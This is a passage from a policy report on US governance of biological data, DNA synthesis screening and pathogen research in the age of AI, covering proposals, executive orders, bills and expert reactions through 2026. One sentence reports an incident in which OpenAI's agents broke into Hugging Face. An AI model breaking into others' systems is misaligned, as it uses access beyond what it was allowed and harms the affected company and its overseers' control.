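The blogger admired the proposal but wanted a faster exception. The rules could automatically exempt any newly discovered human virus and let the panel restore the controls later. That would protect the early response, but any data released in the meantime would stay public permanently.

### A different argument from within EBRC

In May 2026 EBRC published *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, a memo by one of its policy fellows that supports managed access (Judd, 2026). Judd begins by complaining that federal biological data are scattered and hard to combine. A researcher studying microbial diversity may have to deal with ten or more databases, each with its own application process and formats.

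Judd wants Congress to fund a pilot at the Department of Energy in which agencies would keep their own data but researchers would search them through one interface. Users could access most data by clicking to accept the terms. For a middle level, they would have to prove that they belonged to a recognised institution or company. Data with particular privacy, biosecurity or commercial risks would carry extra conditions, and researchers using detailed data on the most tightly regulated pathogens would need biosafety credentials and have to accept monitoring.

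In 2024, EBRC treated controls mainly as an obstacle to research. Judd argues that they make it safe to open more data, because records that are harmless separately can become risky when combined. Researchers might also find one application easier than ten. He cites the UK Biobank as evidence that controlled data can be productive. It links genetic and health records from 500,000 people and has led to more than 18,000 papers.

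EBRC members drew up the 2024 reply together, while Judd wrote the memo under his own name, with EBRC staff among his reviewers, so the memo does not amount to a reversal by EBRC. Judd also does not answer the earlier objection that other scientists could reproduce restricted data.

His approach has other difficulties. He treats the genetic sequences of tightly regulated pathogens as sensitive but notes that many are already in public databases, and new access controls would not remove them. He also models the system on NIH's All of Us programme, although the National Academies committee had doubted that it was a suitable example for governing AI training data.

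### What evidence would settle the disagreement

Supporters of data controls need to show that particular data give a model dangerous abilities it would not otherwise have, and they have some evidence. The protein model ESM3 did worse on viral proteins when its developers left viral sequences out of its training data. Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, performed poorly on human viruses after its developers excluded viruses that infect organisms with complex cells.

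These results concern sequences, which mostly belong in BDL-1. The strictest controls would apply to data linking a virus's genes to its behaviour. Bloomfield and colleagues base this on the assumption that biology is too complicated for a model to predict how a virus behaves from its genes alone. They concede that several models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses replicate and survive, and that the levels would need revision if such models improve enough. They ask for systematic tests that add or remove one dataset at a time. Researchers could run many of these tests on harmless viruses.

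Supporters would also have to show that the data would stay restricted. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that good biological data are expensive and take expertise to produce, which partly answers EBRC's worry about copying. But they accept that the system will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological research adopts similar rules, because a laboratory abroad could otherwise publish data that an American one had to restrict.

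They compare their rules with the limits that scientists already accept on patient data. The comparison shows that researchers can accept having to apply for access and use secure computers. However, scientists have an obvious reason to comply with limits on patient data, because patients are identifiable people with a claim to privacy. A competent team with the same virus could also repeat many of the measurements in another laboratory, which is impossible with a patient's medical history.

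EBRC's side has to show that restrictions would hinder research as much as it expects. Researchers could measure how much worse vaccine or diagnostic models become without the restricted data, or how long scientists wait for approval under existing systems. The AlphaFold 3 protest shows that academics object to losing access to a model, but not that they would refuse to deposit a small class of virus data in a secure environment. A survey of virologists or a trial with volunteer laboratories would be better evidence on that question.

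### No government has adopted the rules

No government appears to have restricted access to pathogen data to limit what AI models can learn. US policy has mostly moved towards collecting and connecting more data. In November 2025 the White House launched the Genesis Mission, which aims to train AI systems on huge scientific datasets. Six months later, Judd complained that agencies were already using biological data under the programme without coordinated rules.

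Congress has received similar encouragement from its own advisers. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource* recommends a "Web of Biological Data", a single entry point for researchers, and federal standards to make data ready for AI. According to Judd, no legislation had created the Web by May 2026. He identifies three relevant Senate bills:

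- The AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act would have NIST define standards for datasets.
- The National Biotechnology Initiative Act would set up a White House office to coordinate them.
- The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act would establish a biotechnology governance office in the Commerce Department.

Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* lists the bill's main provisions, which cover DNA orders, a place to test biosecurity tools, and a review of existing powers. None of these provisions limits access to data.

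The National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure* describes another bill, the Protecting Biological Data as Critical Infrastructure Act, which members of both parties announced on 24 September 2026. It would have the federal cybersecurity agency protect systems that hold genetic and other sensitive biometric data. This would guard against theft but would not set rules for which data virologists may download.

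The data proposal therefore could have influenced little. It came out more than two months after the Genesis Mission began, and a week after Senator Tom Cotton introduced the biosecurity bill on 29 January 2026. The September bill came later but does not contain the proposal's tiers or its board. No official document seems to cite the proposal. The Center for Health Security lists two papers from February and March 2026 on governing biological data, but no submission to an agency on the subject that year, so no official had a duty to read the proposal.

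ASM did better on its other request, for data standards, which the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act would provide. But the commission is a much more likely source of the bill than ASM's letter to NIH, since it had recommended such standards to Congress and Judd describes the bill as carrying out that recommendation. Neither ASM nor the Center for Health Security had a comparable ally on restricting data.

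The British government has come closest to discussing controls. The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reports that in 2026 ministers were considering whether to intervene in partnerships between AI companies and universities that hold large genome datasets. They do not appear to have decided. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reports that the government is also setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised it trusted access to their models for work on detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines.

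## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Governments have been much more willing to regulate orders for synthetic DNA than to restrict data or models. The White House issued rules on DNA orders in 2024 and stricter ones in November 2026. Biologists, biosecurity centres, AI companies and DNA manufacturers had all asked for something similar, so it is hard to tell whose advice mattered.

### How a supplier checks an order

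Synthesis screening checks both the sequence and the customer. The customer sends the supplier the sequence as a string of letters, each standing for a chemical unit called a nucleotide. Software compares the sequence, or the protein it would produce, with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Specialists call a worrying match a "sequence of concern".

An order that produces a match can be legitimate, because vaccine researchers often need pieces of dangerous viruses. Staff at the supplier therefore check who the customer is, where they work and why they want the DNA. They can then fill, delay or reject the order, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains.

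Companies began screening orders for synthetic DNA long before people worried about chatbots. In 2002 researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by companies and the federal government. Many suppliers now belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with a common screening protocol.

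Gammack, who runs a DNA synthesis company, wants binding rules. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, he calls the protocol useful but "largely an honor system". Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, so a supplier that skips it may win business from one that screens.

### Why the agreement is so wide

A supplier can check a DNA sequence the same way whether an AI model designed it or a person copied it from a public database, so screening does not require anyone to decide which AI models are dangerous. People who think AI adds little risk for now, as ASM did in 2025, can therefore support screening for the same reasons as people who fear the next generation of models.

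Screening also restricts biologists less than controls on data would. They keep access to open databases and models, and most would notice screening only when a supplier queried an order. EBRC, which told AISI that restricting public datasets was probably not feasible, has worked for years to make screening effective.

Screening appeals to AI companies partly because somebody else does it. ChinaTalk observes that the burden falls mainly on DNA suppliers, with little effect on AI development. The chief executives who signed the June 2026 open letter were therefore supporting a rule that would barely affect their own products. They may still be right, but their signatures are weaker evidence of concern than an offer to accept limits on their models would have been.

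DNA manufacturers also have a commercial motive to support screening rules, since a rule that binds everyone removes the advantage of careless competitors. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which regulated firms gain too much influence over the rules, among the challenges for screening policy. For example, large suppliers might welcome requirements that small ones could not afford.

The agreement is mostly on the principle of screening orders. People still disagree about which sequences should be flagged, who should test the software, who should pay, and whether the rules should cover customers without federal grants.

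### The 2024 framework

OSTP's 2024 framework made federal research money conditional on screening that HHS had until then only recommended. From 26 April 2025, researchers with federal life sciences funding were supposed to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that print them, only from companies that followed the framework. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025) sets out six duties for suppliers:

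- state publicly, or to the customer and the funding agency, that they follow the framework
- screen orders for sequences of concern
- check the customers who order such sequences
- report suspicious orders
- keep records
- protect their systems and data from intruders.

The first duty was the weakest, because officials relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. A supplier could also choose its own screening software. It was supposed to apply NIST standards where these existed, but did not have to pass a test before selling DNA to a federally funded laboratory.

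OSTP planned to widen the definition of a sequence of concern in a second stage. At first, suppliers had to look for sequences whose best match in a database was an organism or toxin the federal government already regulated, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. They checked each stretch of 200 nucleotides. From 13 October 2026, the length would fall to 50, and suppliers would also have to catch sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even from unregulated organisms.

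The second stage followed 2023 HHS guidance that screening should expand to all such sequences as knowledge and methods improved. This wider screening matters more as AI improves, because designers can use AI to produce sequences less like any found in nature.

The Center for Health Security helped put the framework into practice. Its website offered compliance guides, a sample form for suppliers' statements, a list of companies that had made one and a list of screening tools. Most of the wording in the guide for suppliers came directly from the framework. The centre was advising the government on biosecurity while explaining the government's rules to the companies that had to follow them, which probably taught its staff where the rules were unclear.

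### The order to replace it

The funding condition had been in force for nine days when President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025. The order is mainly about high-risk pathogen research, but it also gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the screening framework so that suppliers would adopt "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening. Its penalties include loss of grants and up to five years without federal life sciences funding.

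Trump had settled on verification and penalties before EBRC sent its recommendations in June. But EBRC's report on the screening system, *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), came out three months before the order, so officials could have drawn on it while writing the order.

The White House also asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan. The Center for Health Security replied in March 2025, and the White House counted more than 10,000 comments in all. In the plan, published on 23 July, officials made three promises on biosecurity. They would require federally funded institutions to use DNA suppliers with robust screening, and would enforce this instead of relying on voluntary statements. OSTP would bring government and industry together on a way for suppliers to share data about potentially fraudulent or malicious customers. CAISI would work with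 security agencies and research institutions to test AI models for national security risks.

The first promise largely repeated the May executive order, so it can be explained without the March comments. Data sharing between suppliers was a newer idea, and commenters may have had more influence there, though the plan does not credit anyone for it.

In its June advice on the replacement framework, EBRC argued for independent tests of suppliers' screening. Weathers (2025), in *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, asked for similar measures in July on behalf of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, including outside audits, red-teaming of suppliers and a role for NIST. He praised the president's order and presented screening as a way to keep America ahead in biotechnology.

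OSTP missed its August deadline for releasing the framework. On 27 October 2025, the Center for Health Security called for its release in a response to OSTP's request for views on regulations that affect AI. OSTP did not publish one for another year.

### Which rules applied in the meantime

Published accounts disagree about what suppliers and researchers had to do between May 2025 and November 2026. ChinaTalk wrote in September 2026 that the Trump administration had "nixed" the 2024 framework. A month later, Ram (2026) told lawyers in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that companies would have to meet the framework's wider definition of dangerous sequences from 13 October.

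The executive order supports Ram, at least in its wording. Trump told officials to revise or replace the framework but did not cancel it in the meantime. On the government page *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, ASPR still said in September 2026 that agencies would revise or replace it. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* still told researchers in June 2026 that they would "likely" have to check that their supplier complied. It named the National Science Foundation and the Departments of Defense, Agriculture and Energy among the funders concerned.

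The framework had lost much of its authority because Trump had revoked the Biden order that produced it and his officials had promised to rewrite it. According to Ram, the government had also not issued its promised guidance on recognising sequences that are dangerous because of what they do. Suppliers had little reason to fear the consequences of ignoring the framework, though careful ones would have kept following it. If the wider definition did take effect on 13 October, it lasted 23 days before the White House replaced the whole framework.

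### What the November 2026 policy requires

The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, or NSTM-6, appeared on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another institution, will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from an "Adherent Supplier". HHS will keep a public list of these suppliers in coordination with the Department of Agriculture, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from CITI Program, a company that trains research staff.

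To qualify, a supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides to a screener that NIST has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders to federal authorities, and keep its screening records and customer communications for at least eight years. DNA providers, machine manufacturers and other vendors can meet these conditions individually or jointly, so a reseller could presumably rely on a manufacturer's screening.

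The main change from 2024 is that suppliers no longer vouch for their own screening. NIST will write the standards, verify the screeners, and maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. NIST will also red-team screeners and suppliers, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Suppliers should therefore reach the same verdict on the same order more often than when each chose its own methods.

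A laboratory that owns a benchtop machine can print DNA without placing an order. OSTP had covered the sale of these machines in 2024. Under the new policy, a machine must not run a job unless a verified screener has authorised it, so screening continues for as long as the laboratory uses the machine. Laboratories may use machines offline in limited cases, under conditions that NIST has verified.

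Screeners will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they cannot resolve. The 2024 framework required only suppliers to report to authorities. NIST will standardise the reporting procedures and deadlines, which should help officials compare reports from different companies.

The penalties follow those in the May 2025 executive order, including the possible five-year loss of funding. Agencies will also treat compliance as relevant to payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from those who defraud it. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to control how their laboratories buy DNA.

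Officials will phase in the requirements over 340 days, so the policy takes full effect in October 2027. According to CITI Program, it will replace the relevant parts of HHS's 2023 guidance only then, so suppliers will still be following voluntary guidance for much of the transition.

### Comparing the requests with the policy

EBRC sent its requests to the administration in a policy paper. The Center for Health Security made one request in its October 2025 reply, and Hopkins, who works at the center, made others in an August 2026 journal article.

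| Request | November 2026 policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EBRC: federally funded researchers buy only from suppliers that have passed an independent screening test | They buy only from Adherent Suppliers, which must use NIST-verified screeners | Adopted, though the formal test applies to the screener |
| EBRC: begin on 1 January 2026 | Full effect in October 2027 | Not adopted |
| Center for Health Security: release the overdue framework | Released on 5 November 2026 | Adopted, a year after the request |
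| Hopkins: build on NIST's tests of screening | NIST sets standards and tests screeners and suppliers | Adopted |
| Hopkins: expand the independent screening industry | Suppliers must send orders to verified screeners | Partly adopted; the rule creates demand for screeners |
| Hopkins: make domestic requirements enforceable | Penalties for recipients of federal life sciences money | Partly adopted; private customers are outside the rule |
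| Hopkins: align with standards from ISO, the international standards body | NIST writes the standards and could draw on ISO's | Unclear |

EBRC's request for an independent test, made 17 months before the policy appeared, is the closest match to it. But the May 2025 order is enough to explain the match, because OSTP could hardly have made screening "verifiable" without some kind of outside check. Weathers had also asked for outside checks, so officials had heard the idea from more than one source.

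EBRC's technical work with NIST may have mattered more than its paper. By August 2026 NIST was running its own programme, described on its page *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*. This work made it more realistic for OSTP to rely on NIST to verify screeners. EBRC and NIST were also developing some of the same ideas together, so the question of who persuaded whom is rather artificial.

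The 50-nucleotide limit had appeared earlier, in HHS's 2023 guidance and in the second stage of the 2024 framework. HHS recorded that it had considered comments on the 2023 guidance, but that does not show that any commenter was responsible for the limit.

The Center for Health Security's call to release the framework seems to have had little effect on the timing. Hopkins's article came out less than three months before the policy, when officials had probably already drafted much of it. But her employer had been working on screening for years and may have made the same points in meetings.

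Events may explain the timing better than letters do. ChinaTalk argues that biosecurity largely dropped off the administration's agenda after 2025, and describes growing recognition of AI risks after incidents in 2026, including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident made warnings about advanced AI look less theoretical, though it had nothing to do with biology.

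The open letter of 3 June 2026 may have helped as well. FAI reports that Nobel laureates and life scientists signed it alongside the AI and DNA executives, so scientists took part as individuals, though no learned society led the effort. But the signatories wanted a law on screening and recordkeeping that would cover customers with no federal funding, whereas the White House set a condition on research funding. The long record-keeping period in the November policy fits the letter's aims, though screening guidance already included a duty to keep records.

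### What critics said about the policy

*Science* reported "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts, according to a summary reproduced in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. The experts spoke as individuals. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese digest of the *Science* story, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University regarded the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had helped write SecureBio's advice to NIST in 2024, also welcomed it but found some of the key wording vague.

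Endy worried most about NIST, which has a lot to do in a short time and whose duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding". Suppliers cannot qualify without a verified screener, and grant holders can buy only from qualified suppliers. If NIST falls behind, officials may have to postpone the purchasing rule or leave researchers with very few suppliers.

Laboratories will bear some of the burden even if the system works smoothly. Esvelt expects a great deal of extra work for biosafety officers at research institutions. A university will have to make sure that its researchers, including those at partner institutions who share its grants, buy from companies on the list. A laboratory whose usual supplier stays off the list will have to find another, and suppliers may raise prices to cover the cost of screening.

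If NIST draws the list of sequences too broadly, screeners will flag a lot of ordinary research. Many genes that help a pathogen cause disease have close relatives in harmless organisms, and a short stretch of DNA is more likely than a long one to occur in both. Staff who spend their time clearing harmless orders will have less attention for the rare dangerous one.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explained that the 2024 framework let suppliers exempt sequences that met the definition but posed no known risk. A single national list makes these decisions more consistent, but one mistake in it could affect every supplier at once. NIST will need a quick way for researchers to report errors.

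Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, has proposed a way to judge whether screening strikes the right balance. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), published the day after the policy came out, restated the organisation's goals for 2030. By then, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. It also wants legitimate customers to still get DNA cheaply and without much trouble.

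NIST's red-teaming could supply the figures for the second goal. Officials would have to decide to collect comparable information on cost and delay, and learned societies would be well placed to ask their members about both.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins was concerned that the screening rules do not cover enough. The rules for benchtop machines apply to new ones, and officials encourage but do not require manufacturers to replace or buy back those already in laboratories. She also pointed out that buying synthetic DNA is only one way to work with a pathogen's genes. She considers screening necessary, but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

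The policy's largest gap is private customers. Officials wrote that agencies should carry it out in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but the Nuclear Threat Initiative found no mechanism to enforce this. Suppliers that serve both grant-funded and private customers may decide that it is easier to screen everyone, as Esvelt hopes. Those that sell only to private customers have little reason to pay for screening. A rule that works through research grants can do little about them, so most of the remaining argument is about Congress.

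### The bills in Congress

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, are sponsoring the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), which would have the Commerce Department require DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* says the requirement would apply to every supplier that sells to US customers, and that the bill provides for audits and tests in which specialists try to defeat the screening.

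The House sent its bill, H.R. 10197, dated 31 August 2026, to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to the legislative tracker PolicySoup (*H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). It appears to be the bill from the Republican August Pfluger and the Democrat Chrissy Houlahan that ChinaTalk describes as narrower than the Senate's.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the sponsors to combine the two bills. Its proposal would cover every provider, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop synthesisers, including their sales to foreign customers. Commerce would have a year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years. NIST would get legal authority to test screeners, including on sequences designed by AI. That authority would make NIST's role more secure than an executive policy can, although Congress would still have to fund it.

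A law of this kind would also help scientific societies that object to the list of sequences or the cost to laboratories, because Commerce would normally have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments on it. OSTP did not have to do this for the November policy.

AEI mentions two further proposals. The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act would have NIST develop technical standards for the accuracy and security of screening. The Securing Gene Synthesis Act would make screening mandatory and restrict where federal agencies may buy DNA. The White House has now given NIST much of the work in the first proposal, so what remains for Congress to add is mainly coverage of private customers.

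Companies also have reason to want a federal law because states may set their own rules. A California bill, AB 1864, would impose similar requirements there, and Gammack warns that differing state rules would be hard to administer. The organisers of the June letter also called for a single national standard. But depending on how Congress wrote it, a national law could prevent states from setting stricter rules.

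The letter's signatories had wanted Congress to act during its current session, but little time remained by the end of 2026. Bills that have not passed lapse when the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors would have to introduce them again. The Nuclear Threat Initiative was already aiming for action early in the next Congress.

### Britain, the European Union and China

The British government published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding duties for sellers of sensitive synthetic DNA in its draft Biotech Act of December 2025, which needs the approval of the European Parliament and member states. If they approve it, the European rules could apply to private customers before the American ones do, even though scientific bodies have given much more public advice on screening in the United States.

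Hopkins suggests that American rules could spread screening without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell to US customers. This is likely to work best with companies that depend on the American market. About 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk, and some may sell mainly at home. ChinaTalk therefore proposed putting screening on the agenda for talks on AI between the US and Chinese governments. Each side could check the other's compliance relatively easily, and neither has a strong reason to object.

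## Rules for pathogen research that begins on a computer

The executive order that led to the new rules on DNA orders is mainly about laboratory research that makes pathogens more dangerous. The US government has set conditions on such research since 2012. Biologists can now do part of it on a computer, so officials have had to decide whether to oversee scientists who design a dangerous virus but never make it.

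Dual-use research of concern is research that scientists do for its benefits but that someone could misuse to cause great harm, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC) and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential* (2025). The danger may lie in an organism, a method or a published result.

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new ability or strengthens one it already has. The controversy is mostly about experiments that could make a pathogen deadlier or help it spread.

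In 2012, researchers reported that they had adapted H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people in flu research. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, such papers prompted the US government to write special rules.

### What OSTP asked in 2023

By 2023 three federal policies covered pathogen research, but none covered work done only on a computer. Under the dual-use policies of 2012 and 2014, a project needed review if it used any of 15 listed agents and toxins and might have one of seven effects, such as making the agent resistant to treatment. A 2017 policy covered funding for experiments that would enhance potential pandemic pathogens.

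In March 2023 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal advisory committee, recommended a single system that would extend the dual-use rules to any pathogen. For computational research, it advised officials only to keep assessing the risks and benefits.

OSTP went further when it asked for comments on 1 September, in the Federal Register's *Request for Information; Potential Changes to the Policies for Oversight* (2023). It asked whether some computational research should need a risk assessment and review, and it suggested a definition with two parts:

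- models that directly enable someone to design an enhanced pandemic pathogen, or a new pathogen or toxin, that a laboratory could construct
- datasets that link genetic or protein sequences to harmful functions well enough for someone to develop such a model.

The White House had considered overseeing these datasets more than two years before researchers writing in *Science* in 2026 proposed restricting very similar data.

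### Why scientific bodies advised against it

People had until 16 October to reply. Four groups advised OSTP not to extend the policies to computational research, at least for now.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) wrote that regulating computer modelling of pathogens would be difficult and might be beyond the scope of the update. It said that researchers use models to form hypotheses and develop vaccines, and that modelling can replace riskier laboratory work. The society regarded the danger as theoretical because building a pathogen from a sequence was very difficult. It suggested that the National Academies review the technology to provide evidence for any new rules.

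In his executive order on AI, issued two weeks after OSTP's deadline, President Biden called for a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity. This closely matched ASM's request, but officials had probably drafted most of the long order before they could have read the society's letter.

In *Response to OSTP RFI on Policies for Oversight of DURC and P3CO*, Inglesby, Cicero and colleagues called it "premature" to include computational work. The group included staff of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, writing in their individual capacities, and colleagues from Harvard, Stanford and elsewhere. They argued that nobody had yet worked out which kinds of information were most dangerous, and that university biosafety committees did not normally oversee computer models. It could also be hard to tell beforehand whether somebody would misuse a model built for a harmless purpose, and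 badly designed rules might discourage scientists from using computers in place of risky experiments.

The group did expect the government to oversee such work eventually. It wanted officials to monitor AI closely and, with help from the federal advisory board, set a target for making recommendations.

Inglesby and colleagues wanted the laboratory rules to cover any pathogen, and they opposed blanket exemptions for vaccine research and disease surveillance. ASM wanted to keep those exemptions. Since the two groups disagreed so much about laboratory experiments, their agreement about computer-based research probably reflected the state of the technology more than their general attitude to rules.

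The Center for Health Security later changed its position. By December 2024, 14 months after its staff had told OSTP to wait, it was asking AISI for a system in which reviewers could refuse approval before a developer built certain biological models.

EBRC's *Potential Changes to the Policies for Oversight of Dual Use Research* (2023) accepted that computational research raised legitimate concerns but argued that pathogen policies were the wrong place to deal with them. Some of the dangers, such as proteins engineered to degrade military materials, don't involve pathogens. EBRC also argued that OSTP's definition could cover AlphaFold 2, because someone might use it to make a toxin more stable in heat. It thought that reviewing every federally funded project to develop protein engineering tools would waste time and put American researchers behind their peers abroad.

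EBRC preferred controls on access to pathogen DNA, because a design cannot cause disease until somebody makes it. It added that companies that screen DNA orders could use some of the models OSTP was considering restricting.

The Council on Governmental Relations (COGR), which represents more than 200 universities and affiliated institutions, made a similar argument in its *Response to Request for Information on Potential Changes to the Policies* (2023). It called computational results "ultimately just predictive" and pointed out that the existing policies already covered any laboratory tests of those predictions. It also thought that universities would have to monitor the publication of datasets, and that limits on sharing the COVID-19 virus's genetic sequence would have delayed vaccines.

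COGR's argument works for a university scientist who designs a virus and then wants to make it, because a review panel would see the second step. It is weaker for misuse, because someone who downloads a published model or design and builds the virus in secret will not ask a panel for approval. EBRC's answer was control over DNA, but the government's guidance on screening DNA orders was still voluntary in 2023.

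The University of California's *UC Comments on OSTP's RFI on Proposed Changes to DURC and P3CO* warned more generally that a broad policy could slow computational work, vaccine research and surveillance.

### The 2024 policy: voluntary oversight

OSTP had promised to use the comments in revising its policy, and NIH told researchers in *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Seeking Input* that OSTP would consider them before finalising anything. The resulting *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* merged the three older policies and came out on 6 May 2024.

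OSTP put computational research in a section of voluntary guidance. It encouraged institutions to oversee any work, regardless of funding, that could lead to models "directly enabling the design" of an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a new agent or toxin. Institutions would weigh the benefits and risks, decide whether the research should go ahead and, where appropriate, plan how to share the results.

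The OSTP guidance closely follows the first part of the 2023 definition in describing the worrying models, but drops the idea of compulsory review. It no longer treats making a dataset as a reason for review, and mentions datasets only as something to consider when sharing results.

The order of events suggests that the replies had some effect, but officials might have reached the same result without them. OSTP raised the possibility of required reviews, several prominent respondents advised against requiring them, and the final policy made oversight voluntary. But OSTP had presented its definition only as "one possible way" to cover the research, and its own advisory board had recommended no more than continued assessment.

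Respondents who wanted exemptions for vaccines and surveillance also got much of what they asked for. Officials listed basic surveillance and vaccine production among activities that would not typically fall into the policy's second category, which covered enhanced pandemic pathogens.

### The May 2025 order and the letter led by ASM

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 the day before. According to ASPR's *High Consequence Research Oversight*, the order required agencies to revise or replace the policy. The order also suspended federally funded research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" until new rules were ready. NIH notified its grantees about the order on 7 May and 18 June.

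On 29 July, ASM and 40 other organisations wrote to Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, to complain about how agencies were carrying out the order (ASM, 2025). The other signatories included the American Society for Virology, the American Association of Immunologists, the Infectious Diseases Society of America and the Association of American Medical Colleges, along with patient groups, several research institutes and a few universities.

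The letter's main example was tuberculosis research, where the signatories said NIH had halted experiments that had been standard and safe for more than 40 years. They also reported that agency staff disagreed about what the order meant. They asked the administration for transparent, evidence-based policymaking and funding for laboratory safety and training, and offered to meet officials.

The signatories did not mention AI or computational research, although ASM had written to NIH about AI two weeks earlier. The omission is understandable, because the suspensions were stopping laboratory projects.

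The letter's requests were so general that its effect is hard to judge. A year later, though, the suspension was still in place. Cobb (2026) explained in an article for FASEB, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, that projects NIH had flagged in June 2025 would remain suspended until agencies finished their guidance and set up the new reviews.

### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

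OSTP approved the replacement U.S. policy on 20 July 2026, and the government published it on 28 July. It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning research that could have serious consequences for society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more transmissible, changing which species it infects and recreating an extinct agent. The outcomes closely resemble the seven effects in the older dual-use policies, but those effects triggered a review, whereas the new policy can rule out federal funding altogether.

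Officials also created a category of "potential" dangerous research, which agencies may fund only after a review. A university panel and the lead scientist assess the risks and write a plan to keep the work out of the prohibited category. A single independent federal panel then makes a recommendation to the funding agency, normally within 90 days.

The ban does not cover purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, "unless it involves an entity of concern". The policy applies when a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent that resulted from computational work and would meet the definition.

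Suppose a university team uses an AI model to predict how a bat virus might change to infect people. The ban does not apply if the team produces only predictions, but the policy applies if its grant proposal includes plans to make one of the altered viruses, because the experiment could change which species the virus infects. The lead scientist would have to declare this before applying, and the two panels would examine the project. If the work met the full definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, no federal agency could fund it.

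Despite the exemption, the policy, read literally, still applies in part to scientists who do no laboratory work. All scientists applying for federal life sciences money must assess their project and attest to the result in writing, and the policy's definition of life sciences research includes bioinformatics.

The exemption also means that the ban does not cover harm caused by information alone. Officials listed "an information hazard" among the serious consequences they wanted to prevent, but the ban applies only to research "with a biological agent". A team could therefore publish a dangerous design without breaking the funding rule. If a laboratory funded entirely by private money then built it, the policy would only encourage that laboratory to follow similar procedures.

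The policy gave several departments until mid-November 2026, 120 days, to list entities of concern, meaning countries, institutions and people that officials consider a security risk. Federal money could not support a project in which a university in a listed country trained a protein model, even if nobody planned an experiment.

| Subject | Suggestion in 2023 | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
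| Models that help design dangerous agents | Possible required review | Voluntary oversight by institutions | No ban unless an entity of concern is involved |
| Datasets linking sequences to harmful functions | Possible required review | Something to consider when sharing results | No specific provision |
| Making an agent designed on a computer | Existing laboratory rules | Review if the experiment falls within the policy's two categories | Review, or a ban on federal funding |

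### A group to watch AI and biology

OSTP will set up an interagency group to follow developments where biology and AI meet, including computational research. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* describes the group as an oversight body that will review how people use and develop the technology, but the policy gives it no power to approve or stop anything.

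Officials did not name the group's members, set a date for its first meeting or require it to publish its findings. The panel that reviews laboratory projects, by contrast, must report publicly every year. OSTP has to review the whole policy at least every four years and consider risks from new technology, so the group's work could inform that review.

In 2023 Inglesby and colleagues asked for close monitoring with a target for recommendations. The 2026 policy includes the monitoring but not the target. The 2024 policy also encouraged universities to oversee risky computational research themselves, which the 2026 policy no longer does. The rules for computational research have therefore become looser, while those for laboratory research have become much stricter.

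### How scientific bodies responded

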